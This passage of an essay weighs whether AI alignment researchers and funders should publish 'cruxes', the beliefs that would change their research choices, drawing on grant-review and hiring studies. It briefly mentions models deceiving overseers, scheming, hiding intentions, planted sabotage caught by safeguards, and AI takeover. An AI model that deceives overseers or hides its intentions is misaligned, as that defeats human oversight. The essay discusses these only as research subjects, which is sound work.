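If the funder chooses without testing C, A is the better choice, worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. With a perfect test, the funder would choose A in the 70% of cases where C is true and B in the other 30%, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. The value of information, here the expected improvement in the decision, is 8.5 − 7 = 1.5.

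Real tests are sometimes wrong, so suppose this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether C is true or false. The result supports C in 62% of cases, which raises the funder's credence to about 90%. In the other 38%, the credence falls to about 37%, which makes A worth only 3.7, so the funder should choose B. A succeeds in the 56% of cases where C is true and the test detects it, so the average value is 0.56 × 10 + 0.38 × 5 = 7.5.

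If the test is right only 70% of the time, the funder would learn a good deal about C but would not make a better choice. An unfavorable result would lower the funder's credence in C from 70% to 50%, and at 50% A is worth exactly as much as B, so the funder would gain nothing by switching.

Switching to B after starting on A also sets a team back, because people have to learn new methods and half-finished work loses its value. The table shows the average outcome if this loss is 0, 1 or 2.

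| Test | Switching is free | Switching costs 1 | Switching costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or right 70% of the time | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Right 80% of the time | 7.5 | 7.12 | 7 |
| Perfect | 8.5 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

When switching reduces B's value to the team by 2, B is worth only 3, less than the 3.7 the team can expect from A after a bad result on the 80% test, so the team should carry on with A. Ruth could therefore name a real crux before she starts and be right to ignore the same result two years later. Her statement is most useful early, and she should revise it as she stands to lose more by switching. Nanda also warns, in *My Research Process*, that people who keep switching without exploring anything properly learn nothing.

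Waiting for a test result also leaves less time for the research. If the funder has money for one year, and what a project achieves is proportional to its length, the 80% test is worth a delay of up to about three and a half weeks, and a perfect test is worth a delay of up to about nine weeks.

Testing a crux helps most when the choice is close. At a credence of 50%, a perfect test would add 2.5, but at 95% it would add only 0.25. Researchers confident in their agenda may therefore see little point in testing its main assumption, while an undecided funder has much to gain from the same test. This is a good argument for publishing cruxes, since researchers know which belief matters and can point it out to readers who doubt it.

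The example favors the norm by assuming that the funder knows A would be worth 10 and B would be worth 5. Nobody has figures like that for Ruth's and Daniel's agendas.

### What readers learn before any test

Stating a crux can also help people who never see a test result, because they learn what the research is for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that "AI alignment" covers at least three goals. Some researchers want systems that reliably do the tasks people give them, some want systems that don't worsen social problems such as discrimination, and some want to prevent highly capable systems from taking control.

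Progress toward one of these goals can be a setback for another. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome a method that makes a model state fewer falsehoods, but someone worried about a takeover may object, because it could also make the model more aware of its situation and so better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues therefore want authors to specify which system they are trying to align and by what measure, and to state their background commitments more explicitly.

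A funder can use this information at once, if only to avoid paying for work that defeats the funder's own purpose. But a background commitment is not yet a crux. Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument and have no data on how often the goals conflict, but they propose measuring how often methods that reduce falsehoods also increase the abilities a scheming model would need. If that almost never happened, the two camps could support the same work on falsehoods.

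Inferring other people's cruxes is risky here too. Jha and colleagues reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer other goals must think a takeover is implausible. But a researcher might think a takeover quite likely and still work on discrimination, because she is good at that research or because she sees no way to prevent one.

### The objection from research taste

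The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. People recognize a friend's face but can't explain how. Polanyi thought scientists use this kind of tacit knowledge to choose problems. A good problem leads to something nobody has found yet, so a scientist who chooses well must have some sense of the answer before being able to state it.

Some AI researchers describe taste in much the same way. The essay *Two rules for good research taste* calls it tacit knowledge that people can't effectively pass on without direct experience. Its author feels it as reflexive excitement or skepticism about a new idea, and in extreme cases as a faster heartbeat or disgust. According to *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), researchers need taste to choose problems, notice which odd results deserve attention, design experiments that separate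 rival hypotheses, and pick out the claim worth reporting. If Ruth's preference for training comes from years of such judgments, a list of three beliefs won't capture it.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published discussion, one participant asks whether worthwhile research needs a theory of change worked out backward from the final goal. The alternative is to start because "something here seems promising, even if I struggle to articulate exactly what", and revise the hunch as results come in. Someone who works this way has no crux to publish at the start.

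Early exploration is the clearest case where asking for a crux doesn't help. One of Nanda's examples begins with the question of what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. No answer to that question would give a funder a reason to stop supporting the work. A later question, whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt in the marker that ends the user's turn, is precise enough to test. Nanda finds that the hard part is often discovering which questions to ask, and that junior researchers get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis. Asking them for a crux at this stage would make them more likely to get stuck.

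A project supervised by Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", where "the Assistant" is the character that a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this character. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to trick into misbehaving. Google DeepMind generally recommends objective tests, but concedes in its account of the project that the work might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for such a test at the beginning.

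One reader took the objection further in the comments on Google DeepMind's post, arguing that it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

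Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because we have forgotten most of the curious people who found nothing. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest discoveries and thinks part of the field should do it. But it thinks the hard part is knowing which ideas deserve years of persistence. It also expects researchers to do too much curiosity-driven work, because many of them enjoy it most. This expectation is an impression, and the team's members disagree about how much of this work there should be.

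### Variety across the field

Even if each funder's demand for a crux were reasonable, the field as a whole could suffer. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and measurable improvements, the measurable goal crowds out the other. Researchers who want deep understanding have their own reason to resist this. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares safety methods that work for unknown reasons with fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs, which leaves nobody able to tell when the fix will stop working.

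Suppose ten funded projects all depend on one assumption that is 60% likely to be true, and will succeed or fail together. An eleventh project of the same kind adds nothing to the chance that at least one succeeds. Adding a project that nobody can justify in words, but that has a 10% chance of success independent of the assumption, raises that chance from 60% to 64%. A funder who compared projects one at a time would reject the project with the 10% chance.

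However, the funder can discover that ten projects share an assumption only if the researchers state it. Crux statements can therefore preserve variety in research if funders use them to choose projects that rest on different assumptions, but they can reduce it if funders make them a condition of funding.

Polanyi's own defense of scientific freedom fits the first use. Arguing against central planning of research, he compared scientists to people putting together a giant jigsaw puzzle, who do best when each can see and respond to the pieces the others have just placed. Scientists who publish their assumptions remain free to choose their own problems, and they help others see what research is missing.

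### When taste deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied firefighters and other experts who used it well. After working together for several years, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of what mattered.

One of their examples supports the defenders of taste. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers asked them about particular babies and identified a range of signs. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program. A funder who had insisted on an explanation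 at the start would have rejected sound judgments.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition can be trusted only when the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because mistaken intuitions feel the same as skilled ones.

Only some judgments in alignment research meet these conditions. Ruth may learn within days whether an experiment gave a clear answer, but learning whether a whole project was a good idea takes longer. Olah estimates that testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. Four a year would add up to 40 in a decade, whereas chess masters put in an estimated 10,000 hours of practice at a game with clear results. Researchers get even less feedback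 on whether an agenda will make much more capable systems safe. That judgment resembles the long-term political forecasts that Kahneman and Klein consider practically impossible.

They call expertise "fractionated" when people are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting fraud. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends. Years of being right about experiments could make Ruth and her funders too confident in her choice of agenda.

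Researchers can get faster feedback from substitutes, but these have flaws. Olah suggests listing ideas and asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. This teaches a student to predict the mentor's ratings, which helps only to the extent that the mentor has good taste. One researcher told Olah that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, though Olah warned against generalizing from people who succeeded. Olah also recommends watching what happens when other people try one's ideas. This can add a lot of information because researchers pursue so few of their own ideas. In *My Research Logfile*, Carlini says he carried out only about one in five of the paper ideas he had considered good enough to write down.

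Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands. A research community can have a milder version of this problem. If its members admire a method, they will publish and cite papers that use it, and young researchers will learn that choosing it is good taste. Olah asks researchers to consider how their community's taste has been wrong over the past few years. In interpretability, the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders would be an obvious candidate.

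This reply weakens the case for trusting taste about whole agendas, but it doesn't show that stated cruxes lead to better choices, because explicit reasoning about the distant future gets just as little feedback. Simple formulas often beat expert judgment where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas did better than experts in 63 and worse in eight. But a formula needs many similar cases and a measurable outcome, and the choice of an alignment agenda offers neither. The more limited advantage of a stated crux is that other people can examine it and sometimes test it, which they can't do with Ruth's hunch.

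The interviews with the nurses also suggest a better way to find out what Ruth knows. A funder could ask which project she nearly chose last year and what put her off, then go through several such decisions with her. Another option is Klein's "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. Each reason is a candidate crux, and nobody has to explain why they liked the plan.

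### Which work suits the norm

Funders and readers should ask for different things from different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Does a crux statement help? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A decision with a quick test, such as Hanna and Luis's | Yes | A predicted result, and a choice for each outcome |
| An agenda whose main assumption researchers can test on present models, such as Ruth's | Yes, especially before switching becomes expensive | A complete statement with a date |
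| An agenda against a threat nobody can observe yet, such as Daniel's | Partly | The assumption, any early signs, and what would make another agenda more attractive |
| Early exploration | Rarely | A promising place to look, and a date for review |
| Work that is useful on most assumptions, such as shared datasets | Rarely | Who will use it and what it will cost |

Daniel's agenda is the hardest to classify, because he can test now whether his safeguards catch planted sabotage but may have to wait years to learn whether capable models hide their intentions. He should publish his beliefs on both questions and state them separately.

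In exploratory research, a review date serves some of the same purpose as a crux. Google DeepMind advises researchers who run out of time without an objective test to take at most one extension, with its own deadline, and to discuss it with someone outside the project. It accepts more time for slow work such as designing new kinds of model. It would also relax these limits for a team like Lindsey's, which has unusually good taste and early access to new models that few people have studied.

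A funder who accepts this could reserve part of each year's budget for exploration and ask applicants only for a starting point and a review date. If Ruth found something promising by that date, she would probably have a belief she could name and test. The funder could then ask for a crux before paying for the next stage.

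## Whether the norm rewards people who argue well

A funder who asks Ruth and Daniel for crux statements will learn something about their research and something about how well they write. Critics of the norm worry that the writing will count for too much. Their argument has three premises:

1. Skill at stating reasons and skill at research are different, and some people have much more of one than the other.
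2. People who read a statement can't fully discount how well its author writes.
3. Asking for cruxes gives writing more weight than it would otherwise have.

If all three are true, the norm moves money, jobs and standing toward articulate people whether or not their research is better. The last premise is easy to overlook. Ruth and Daniel already have to write proposals, and half a page with a number and a date may leave less room for eloquence than the ten-page proposal it accompanies.

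Nobody seems to have tested these premises on crux statements. The closest evidence comes from research grants and job applications, where researchers can compare what people wrote with what they did afterwards.

### How well proposals predict results

The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, asks panels of scientists to score proposals. In 2015 two economists published an analysis of more than 130,000 projects that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared projects from the same field and year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, career stage, earlier grants and institution. Projects that scored about ten percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

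This counts against a simple version of the charge. The economists controlled for earlier grants, partly as a measure of skill at writing proposals, and the result hardly changed. The panels seem to have noticed something about the research that neither the applicant's record nor practice at applying could explain.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the analysis included projects with scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalyzed the 102,740 projects with percentile scores of 20 or better and found that the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If we pick one project at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited project has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the projects with the best possible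 score, 17% produced no citations.

The two results are compatible. In the data Fang and colleagues used, a score ten points better is associated with about 96 more citations, but the standard deviation among projects with similar scores is about 600. Following the scores therefore helps an agency that funds thousands of projects a good deal, but helps someone choosing between Ruth and Daniel very little.

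The NIH data show that experts can't tell much from written plans about which of several good projects will turn out best. There is no obvious reason they should do better with written cruxes. Weak prediction doesn't show that good writers are poor researchers, because research is hard to predict and the scores covered methods, laboratories and past work as well as prose.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured writing more directly, using data from Freelancer.com, where people apply for small coding jobs with a short proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how closely each proposal addressed the job. Before such models were widely used, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring,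 because it took effort, and effort predicted who would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert estimated a correlation of 0.55 between tailoring and ability, assuming that abler people find it easier to write a good proposal. If the estimate is roughly right, the two skills overlapped a good deal, but many able people may still have written poor proposals.

One debater can also be more persuasive than another without having the better position more often. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated political and social questions for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, a 2023 language model. The researchers assigned sides at random, so neither people nor GPT-4 had the better side more often. When the researchers gave GPT-4 its opponent's age, education, politics and other personal details, the odds that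 the opponent would end up closer to its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human debaters.

Knowing the audience made GPT-4 more persuasive without making its position any truer. A researcher who knows what a funder already believes has a similar advantage and can choose a crux that the funder will find sensible.

### What readers can discount

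Reviewers mostly don't agree with each other, which suggests that they don't all fall for good writing in the same way. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers judge 25 applications and found no agreement about their quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it.

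That result is partly due to the choice of applications, all of which eventually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, used data on the full range of submissions to show that a study of only the best ones is likely to find zero agreement even if reviewers can tell good applications from bad.

The largest recent study found low agreement but not zero. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed data from four Norwegian funders, who supplied 134,991 reviews. They calculated the reliability of a single reviewer's score, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

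k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

A small funder with two readers per application could therefore expect a reliability between 0.31 and 0.45. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 readers. Experts on an application's subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

Disagreement on this scale makes funding partly arbitrary, but it doesn't by itself favor articulate people. A bad reader is as likely to hurt an articulate applicant as any other. Readers could still have a small, steady preference for good writing that this randomness hides, and its effect would add up over hundreds of decisions.

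Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, tested whether reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, favored elaborate vocabulary. In 2018, each standard deviation of extra elaborateness in an abstract's general vocabulary was associated with a human review score about 0.14 standard deviations higher. By 2025 this advantage had disappeared. To check whether the papers or the reviewers had changed, Zheng used AI reviews of papers from all eight years, which one family of models had written within a few months in 2025. The AI reviewer gave elaborate vocabulary about the same advantage in the newest papers as in the oldest, at 0.08 standard deviations. Zheng concludes that human reviewers stopped trusting elaborate vocabulary once it took no effort to produce.

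Another possible explanation is that human reviewers had always ignored vocabulary and judged the research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints and found that complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with its help. Reviewers who judged only the research would therefore have given elaborate papers lower scores as weak AI-assisted papers became more common, while an AI reviewer that missed the weaknesses would not have. On either explanation, long words did not fool the human reviewers for long. But they kept giving higher scores to papers whose sentences varied in length, so discounting one feature of style doesn't mean discounting all of them.

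Evidence from grant panels is mixed. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated from word patterns how much AI had contributed to proposals from two large US universities, then compared proposals by the same scientist. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with heavy AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with light use. At the National Science Foundation, there was no clear difference. The difference at the National Institutes of Health may not be due to fluent writing, because scientists may have used AI more on proposals that were stronger for some other reason.

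The proposals with more AI use also resembled recently funded projects more closely. Wording alone probably doesn't explain this, because proposals from 2021 remained about as distinctive after Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite them. If researchers use AI to draft crux statements, many of them may name the same assumptions. That would hide the differences between agendas that a funder needs to see.

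### When anyone can write fluently

Written applications were useful to employers partly because they took effort to write. In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some of its members a tool that wrote tailored applications with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that weaker writers gained most from it. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%, while the correlation between an applicant's reputation score and a reply rose by 22%. According to Galdin and Silbert, tailored proposals also stopped predicting who would complete the job.

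When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, although one might expect able people who write badly to benefit. Employers had to rely on price, reputation and other visible traits, which explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The simulation may exaggerate the damage. Cui and colleagues, who followed the real market for about five months after the tool appeared, found no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs workers completed.

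Language models weaken the objection that the norm rewards people who argue well. They let people who write badly produce a fluent statement with little effort, so eloquence should be less of an advantage than it used to be. But readers who no longer trust the writing need another way to judge a statement, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers may turn to the author's pedigree and institution. In alignment research, that would favor people who have worked at a well-known lab or already know the funder.

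Fluency may also help most with the parts of a crux statement that matter least. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. A language model can easily supply the standard parts of a crux statement, including credences that obey the averaging rule, but it can't make Ruth's three models behave well on week-long tasks.

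*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyzes the choice between written work and evidence that is harder to fake. To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose any researcher would spend up to 10 units of effort to gain a reputation as a strong one. Without AI, a page of convincing analysis takes a strong researcher 1 unit and a weak one 2. A weak researcher won't write more than five pages to pass as strong, so a strong one can stand out by writing slightly more than five, which takes about 5 units. Now suppose AI reduces the effort per page to 0.5 units for the strong researcher and 0.6 for the weak one. The strong researcher then has to write about 17 pages to stand out, which takes 8.3 units, so they are worse off even though each page takes less effort.

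A supervised trial could be a better way to stand out. If each day takes 1 unit of effort from a weak researcher and 0.2 from a strong one, ten days are enough to deter the weak one and take only 2 units from the strong one. Vaccari assumes that more able people have a bigger advantage in such trials than in writing, which is plausible for running experiments but may not hold for every kind of research. In the model, more checking isn't always better, because an AI company may respond by selling to different customers, and readers may end up learning less. Alignment is probably too small a market for any company to do this.

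### From grants to alignment

The comparison with science funding is weak in several ways. A citation count measures influence on other scientists, and an alignment agenda could be influential without making any system safer. NIH reviewers also judge long plans, which, unlike Ruth's complete statement, needn't say which result would end the project. None of the grant studies looked at what happens when readers have a prediction they can check later. Freelance jobs are even less like alignment research, because the employer soon finds out whether the work is good.

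Alignment is also a small field, so funders can often call an applicant or someone who has worked with them. A call makes it harder for applicants to rely on polished writing, but it favors people who talk well or are well connected.

Some funders have worried about favoring work that is easy to defend in writing. Karnofsky raised this problem in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for a few large successes. He feared that Open Philanthropy's staff would anticipate having to explain a grant publicly and avoid good projects whose case was too complicated to summarize. In its 2023 contest, Open Philanthropy sometimes rewarded essays that argued clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. That is a reasonable way to judge essays, but it would be a mistake to judge research projects that way.

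These accounts describe intentions, and alignment funders have published little that would let anyone compare their written assessments with project outcomes, as the economists could do for NIH. Until they publish more, nobody can say how much eloquence has mattered in this field.

### Ways to game a crux statement

Researchers who want credit for openness without the risk of having to stop can name a crux that is almost certain to hold. Suppose Ruth promised to end her work if training turned out to have no effect on how models behave. She could give a credence, a test and a date, and the statement would look complete. But if the chance that the crux will end the project is one in a thousand, readers learn almost nothing from the statement. Another sign of the problem is that Daniel, who doubts her agenda, would give the same probability, since a useful crux is one that the agenda's critics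 think may fail.

An untestable crux can sound more impressive than a testable one. Ruth might write that her agenda depends on models acquiring "genuinely good values". To check whether this crux is testable, a funder could ask her and Daniel to write down separately which experimental results would count as failure. If their answers have little in common, no result will oblige her to give up the agenda.

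Some cruxes can be tested only after the next funding decision, and no earlier evidence would count for or against them. If Daniel's money runs out in 2028 and his crux can't fail before 2040, it won't affect any decision about his grant. Daniel may have an honest reason for the late date, since the systems he worries about don't exist yet, but he should still be able to name some early result that would make him more or less worried.

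A long list can protect an agenda as well as a vague crux does. Suppose Ruth lists 12 assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. What this means depends on how many have to fail before she stops:

| She would stop if | Chance that she stops |
|---|---|
| Any one assumption fails | 72% |
| At least five fail | 0.4% |
| All 12 fail | One in a trillion |

Without the rule in the first column, readers can't tell whether the agenda is fragile or practically immune to evidence. People whose reasons really are spread out can still give at least a rough rule. If Ruth can't say which combination of failures would stop her, or changes the rule whenever an assumption fails, readers can't learn from her list what would stop her.

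People may also defend a published crux because retracting it would be embarrassing. Readers should be most alert to this just after an unfavorable result, when an author who was happy with the test beforehand may object that the models were too small, or that five times the rate of misbehavior was the wrong threshold. Sometimes the objection is correct. To judge it, readers can keep a dated copy of the statement and check whether the author would have accepted a favorable result from the same test, and whether the author's credence has moved at all.

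Embarrassment can also lead researchers to abandon good work. Ruth may realize before any result comes in that her plan didn't depend on the crux she stated. If readers treat every correction as an evasion, she may drop the plan anyway to keep her word. A correction made before the result, with an explanation, deserves credit. A team can also gain respect by publishing negative results about its own method, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with sparse autoencoders.

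Bad faith is hard to prove from a single statement, especially since people make honest mistakes about their own cruxes, but many statements together are more revealing. If 20 researchers each give their crux a 20% chance of failing, and the cruxes are independent, the chance that none fails is about 1%. If cruxes never fail in a field, its researchers have probably been choosing safe ones or explaining away bad results.

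### The case for asking anyway

Looking for what would change your own mind is nearly the opposite of debating. The people in the GPT-4 experiment had to defend the side they were given, so they had no reason to mention the weak points in their own case. Stating a crux requires someone to point out a weak point. Once Ruth has named a belief and a result that would count against it, Daniel can test that belief without going through the rest of her case.

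A specific crux also makes it easier for readers who aren't skilled at argument to judge someone who is. Checking whether two of three models misbehaved more than five times as often on long tasks takes much less skill than finding the flaw in a persuasive essay about how training generalizes. An unknown researcher can also make a prediction as easily as the head of a famous lab can. For a newcomer, one surprising prediction that comes true may be the quickest way to get noticed.

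Funders who ignored cruxes would need other criteria, and those favor certain people too. Reputation and connections favor people who are already established. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals and found that they agreed most about the investigator. With three reviewers, the reliability of those ratings was about 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the proposal's overall impact. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting papers and grants, which would lead them to agree whether or not those counts measure good research.

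There is better evidence for relying on track record than for relying on reputation in general. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants. The institute chooses people more than projects, commits to them for several years and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations as the comparison suggested they would have without its support. They also produced more papers that did badly by the scientists' own earlier standards, as one would expect of people taking risks.

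This is a good reason to give proven researchers freedom, and it suggests that a funder shouldn't cut off an excellent scientist for writing a poor crux statement. However, the institute's scientists also had longer funding and different feedback, so the selection method alone may not explain the result. Both groups already had outstanding records, so the study doesn't help a funder choose among people who have just finished their degrees, and a field as young as alignment has many of them.

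A weak point in the defense of the norm is that Ruth may get a grant and a reputation for candor on the day she publishes her statement, but the statement exposes her to failure only when the result arrives. For the months or years in between, readers have only her writing to judge. If they forget to look at the result, the norm rewards good statements. The premise that asking for cruxes gives writing more weight is therefore true when readers admire a statement without checking the result, and probably false when they check.

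### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies make the prose count for less or the result count for more.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Share cruxes privately with one reviewer | Researchers can admit doubts and correct mistakes without embarrassment | Other readers learn nothing, and personal liking may influence the reviewer |
| Score predictions | Accuracy earns credit, however plain the writing | Results take time, and people may pick easy questions |
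| Bet on results | Careless confidence becomes expensive | People with little money can't take part on equal terms |
| Fund a short trial | The funder sees some of the work | Someone has to supervise it, and slow research looks bad |
| Judge work and statement separately | A good statement can't lift weak work unnoticed | Reading takes twice as long, and newcomers have little work to show |

A private exchange suits an early draft. Ruth could tell a reviewer that she is unsure whether her longest test will work, a doubt she might leave out of a public statement. The reviewer can ask her what she means, and so depends less on her writing. The two could agree to publish the crux with the result, so that outsiders still get some of the benefit.

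One way to score a prediction is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Ruth's 20% chance of a bad result would score 0.64 if the result was bad and 0.04 if it wasn't, so her expected score is 0.16 if she believes the 20%. If she said 5% to look more confident, her expected score would worsen to about 0.18. The rule therefore rewards honesty, but someone who predicts only near-certainties will score almost perfectly, so the funder should compare Ruth with someone else who forecast the same result. If Daniel had said 50% and Ruth's models behaved well, his score would be 0.25 and hers 0.04.

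Bets have the same strengths and weaknesses as scores, but they also involve money. Lewis's bets about CFAR forced both sides to say exactly what would count as success. Small stakes are enough for that, and they exclude fewer people than large ones.

Trials come closest to Vaccari's harder evidence. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin's suggestion that an employer hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. For a year-long research project, that would be about five weeks. The funder would learn whether Ruth designs careful experiments and reports awkward results, but not whether her agenda makes future systems safer, so the trial would test the researcher more than the crux.

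A funder could judge applicants' work separately from their statements by having one reader look at past papers and code and another look only at the cruxes. If the two disagreed strongly, the funder could interview the applicant. A cheaper option is to have a language model rewrite every statement in the same plain style before anyone reads it. Qian and colleagues' test with the 2021 proposals suggests that rewriting can leave the substance roughly unchanged, but models sometimes change the meaning of text they were only asked to tidy, so applicants should approve the new version.

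Funders can also stop trying to rank the best applications. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick out the top 20% and that the agency choose among them at random or according to its priorities. This fits with *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, which reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the time for top-scoring ones. A lottery among good applications would remove any remaining advantage of polish. But it would also discard whatever the funder had learned from trials, old predictions and conversations, which in a field as small as alignment may be more than the application contains.
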